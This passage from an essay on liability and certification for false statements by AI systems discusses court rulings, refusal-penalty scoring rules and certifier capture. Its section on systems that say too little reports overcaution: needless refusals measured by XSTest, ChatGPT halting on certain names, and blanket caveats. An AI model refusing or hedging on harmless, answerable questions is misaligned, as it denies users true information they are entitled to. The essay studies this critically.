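The Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements, which made Google responsible for them. In an American court, the same finding could help Google claim free-speech protection, although Google could still be liable for defamation. German law protects false statements of fact less than American law does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has long held that freedom of opinion doesn't cover factual claims that are demonstrably untrue or that the speaker knows to be untrue.

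### When systems say too little

A standard can suppress true statements even if every ruling is right. A developer is penalized when its system produces a false statement, but usually not when the system refuses a question it could have answered. Useful answers may therefore disappear without anyone ordering their removal or appealing against it.

The hat shop could program its agent to refer every question about sun protection to a doctor. The shop would never again pay for a false claim about ultraviolet light, but a customer who wanted the laboratory's figure wouldn't get it.

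Blocking a person's name is a crude way to prevent defamation, because it also blocks every true statement about that person and about everyone who shares the name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it had to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Google similarly restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections in 2024 and referred users to its search engine.

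Röttger, Kirk and colleagues measured needless refusals with *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). With Meta's cautious instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Without those instructions it refused 14%, and GPT-4 refused about 6%. The models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between the two Llama 2 rates is more useful because only the instructions changed.

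Adding one line about abstaining had an even larger effect in Moon's tests of small models. So a developer that responds to a fine by adding a stern warning to its system's instructions may lose many good answers along with the bad ones.

Blanket caveats are a less obvious form of the same problem. If an agent adds "I could be wrong" to 90% of its true statements and 90% of its false ones, the caveat doesn't help the customer tell them apart. A certifier can check for this by comparing how often the agent adds caveats to statements that prove true and to those that prove false.

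### Rewarding useful answers

A certifier could also charge for silence, but a simple charge encourages guessing. Take the scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 3, so that answering is worthwhile above 75% confidence. If every refusal costs s points, the break-even confidence becomes

(3 − s)/4

With a penalty of 1 point for a false statement, a system would score higher by answering whenever it was more than 50% sure. It would refuse less often but make many more false statements.

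The charge should apply only to needless refusals, which the benchmark systems can identify much as they identify negligent falsehoods. A refusal is needless if the benchmark systems, with the same information, give a confident, correct and safe answer. The system can't predict which refusals will count, so the charge will still make it guess slightly more often. With a charge of 0.2 points and an 80% chance that the refusal counts as needless, the break-even confidence falls only from 75% to 71%.

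A minimum answer rate may be simpler for a narrow product. The hat shop's certificate could require its agent to answer at least 95% of the questions its product files settle, as well as keep negligent falsehoods below 1 in 1,000. The agent then couldn't pass by refusing to discuss ultraviolet light. But China's ceiling on refusals shows the risk of setting a minimum answer rate for political questions, which would force systems to speak on subjects where the authorities may accept only one answer.

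On contested subjects, a system can report who holds which view and what evidence they give. An evaluator can check those attributions without deciding who is right. If a system makes a false claim about a named person, the developer can correct that claim and still let the system repeat what reliable sources report about the person.

### Dividing the power to judge

Having several certifiers makes it harder for one group to control what counts as true, but Evans and colleagues note that it also gives a group more bodies to try to capture. If each of three certifiers has an independent 20% chance of being under some group's control, there is about a 49% chance that at least one is controlled and a 0.8% chance that all three are.

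| Rule for approval | Chance that the group can block a true statement | Chance that it can get a false one approved |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier exists | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.8% | 49% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.8% |

If there are three certifiers and developers can choose any one, dissenting views are fairly safe, but liars can pick the most lenient. If all three must agree, liars lose that option, but any one certifier can block a dissenting view. Requiring two out of three reduces both risks but costs at least twice as much as using one certifier. A regulator can also assign certifiers at random, which removes the developer's choice and much of the commercial pressure on certifiers. None of this helps if one minister appoints all three, because they could then all be captured together.

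The right approval rule depends on its purpose. An adjudicator could require two bodies to agree before it imposes a penalty, so that a single captured body can't get a true statement punished. Some lies would then go unpunished, but that is probably the better error to risk when the subject is controversial.

Courts can correct a captured certifier if the judges are independent and the company can afford to appeal. But they are slow. Walters v. OpenAI took another sixteen months after the court refused to dismiss it. A small shop will usually accept a wrongful $2,000 penalty or silence its agent rather than pay a lawyer. A precedent normally settles what the law means, so a later court can still look at new measurements and reach a different conclusion about the hat. Courts' reliance on precedent therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the advice of Evans and colleagues.

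Open methods let outsiders find bias that an appeal would miss. If a certifier publishes its questions, evidence and reasons, critics can repeat the work and check whether it treats similar claims from rival parties alike. However, developers can also train their systems to pass the published questions. To limit this, a certifier could keep its current questions secret and publish them when it replaces them, although critics would then discover a biased test only after it had affected some certificates. The certifier would also have to remove customers' private details from any real chats it released.

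Decentralised bodies are another option. Evans and colleagues suggest Wikipedia, open-source projects and prediction markets as models, because many contributors are harder to pressure than one office. But an organised group can pose as many independent people, as the suspicious ratings of AI agents on blockchains show. Checking identities would make this harder, but it would also help governments find their critics.

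Users could instead choose their own evaluator, much as they choose a newspaper. One customer might follow a medical association and another a consumer group, and their assistants would label or filter the shop's claims accordingly. No official could then silence a view for everybody. But many people would choose an evaluator that agrees with them, so those most inclined to believe a popular falsehood would keep believing it.

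Letting customers choose their own evaluators works for labels but not for penalties. If each customer's evaluator could fine the shop, the same sentence might be lawful in one chat and a violation in the next, and the shop would be safest saying nothing. Penalties therefore need one shared procedure, limited to claims that a measurement or a document can settle. On other questions, people can choose whose judgment to trust, and a system that contradicts an evaluator should lose only the readers who follow that evaluator.
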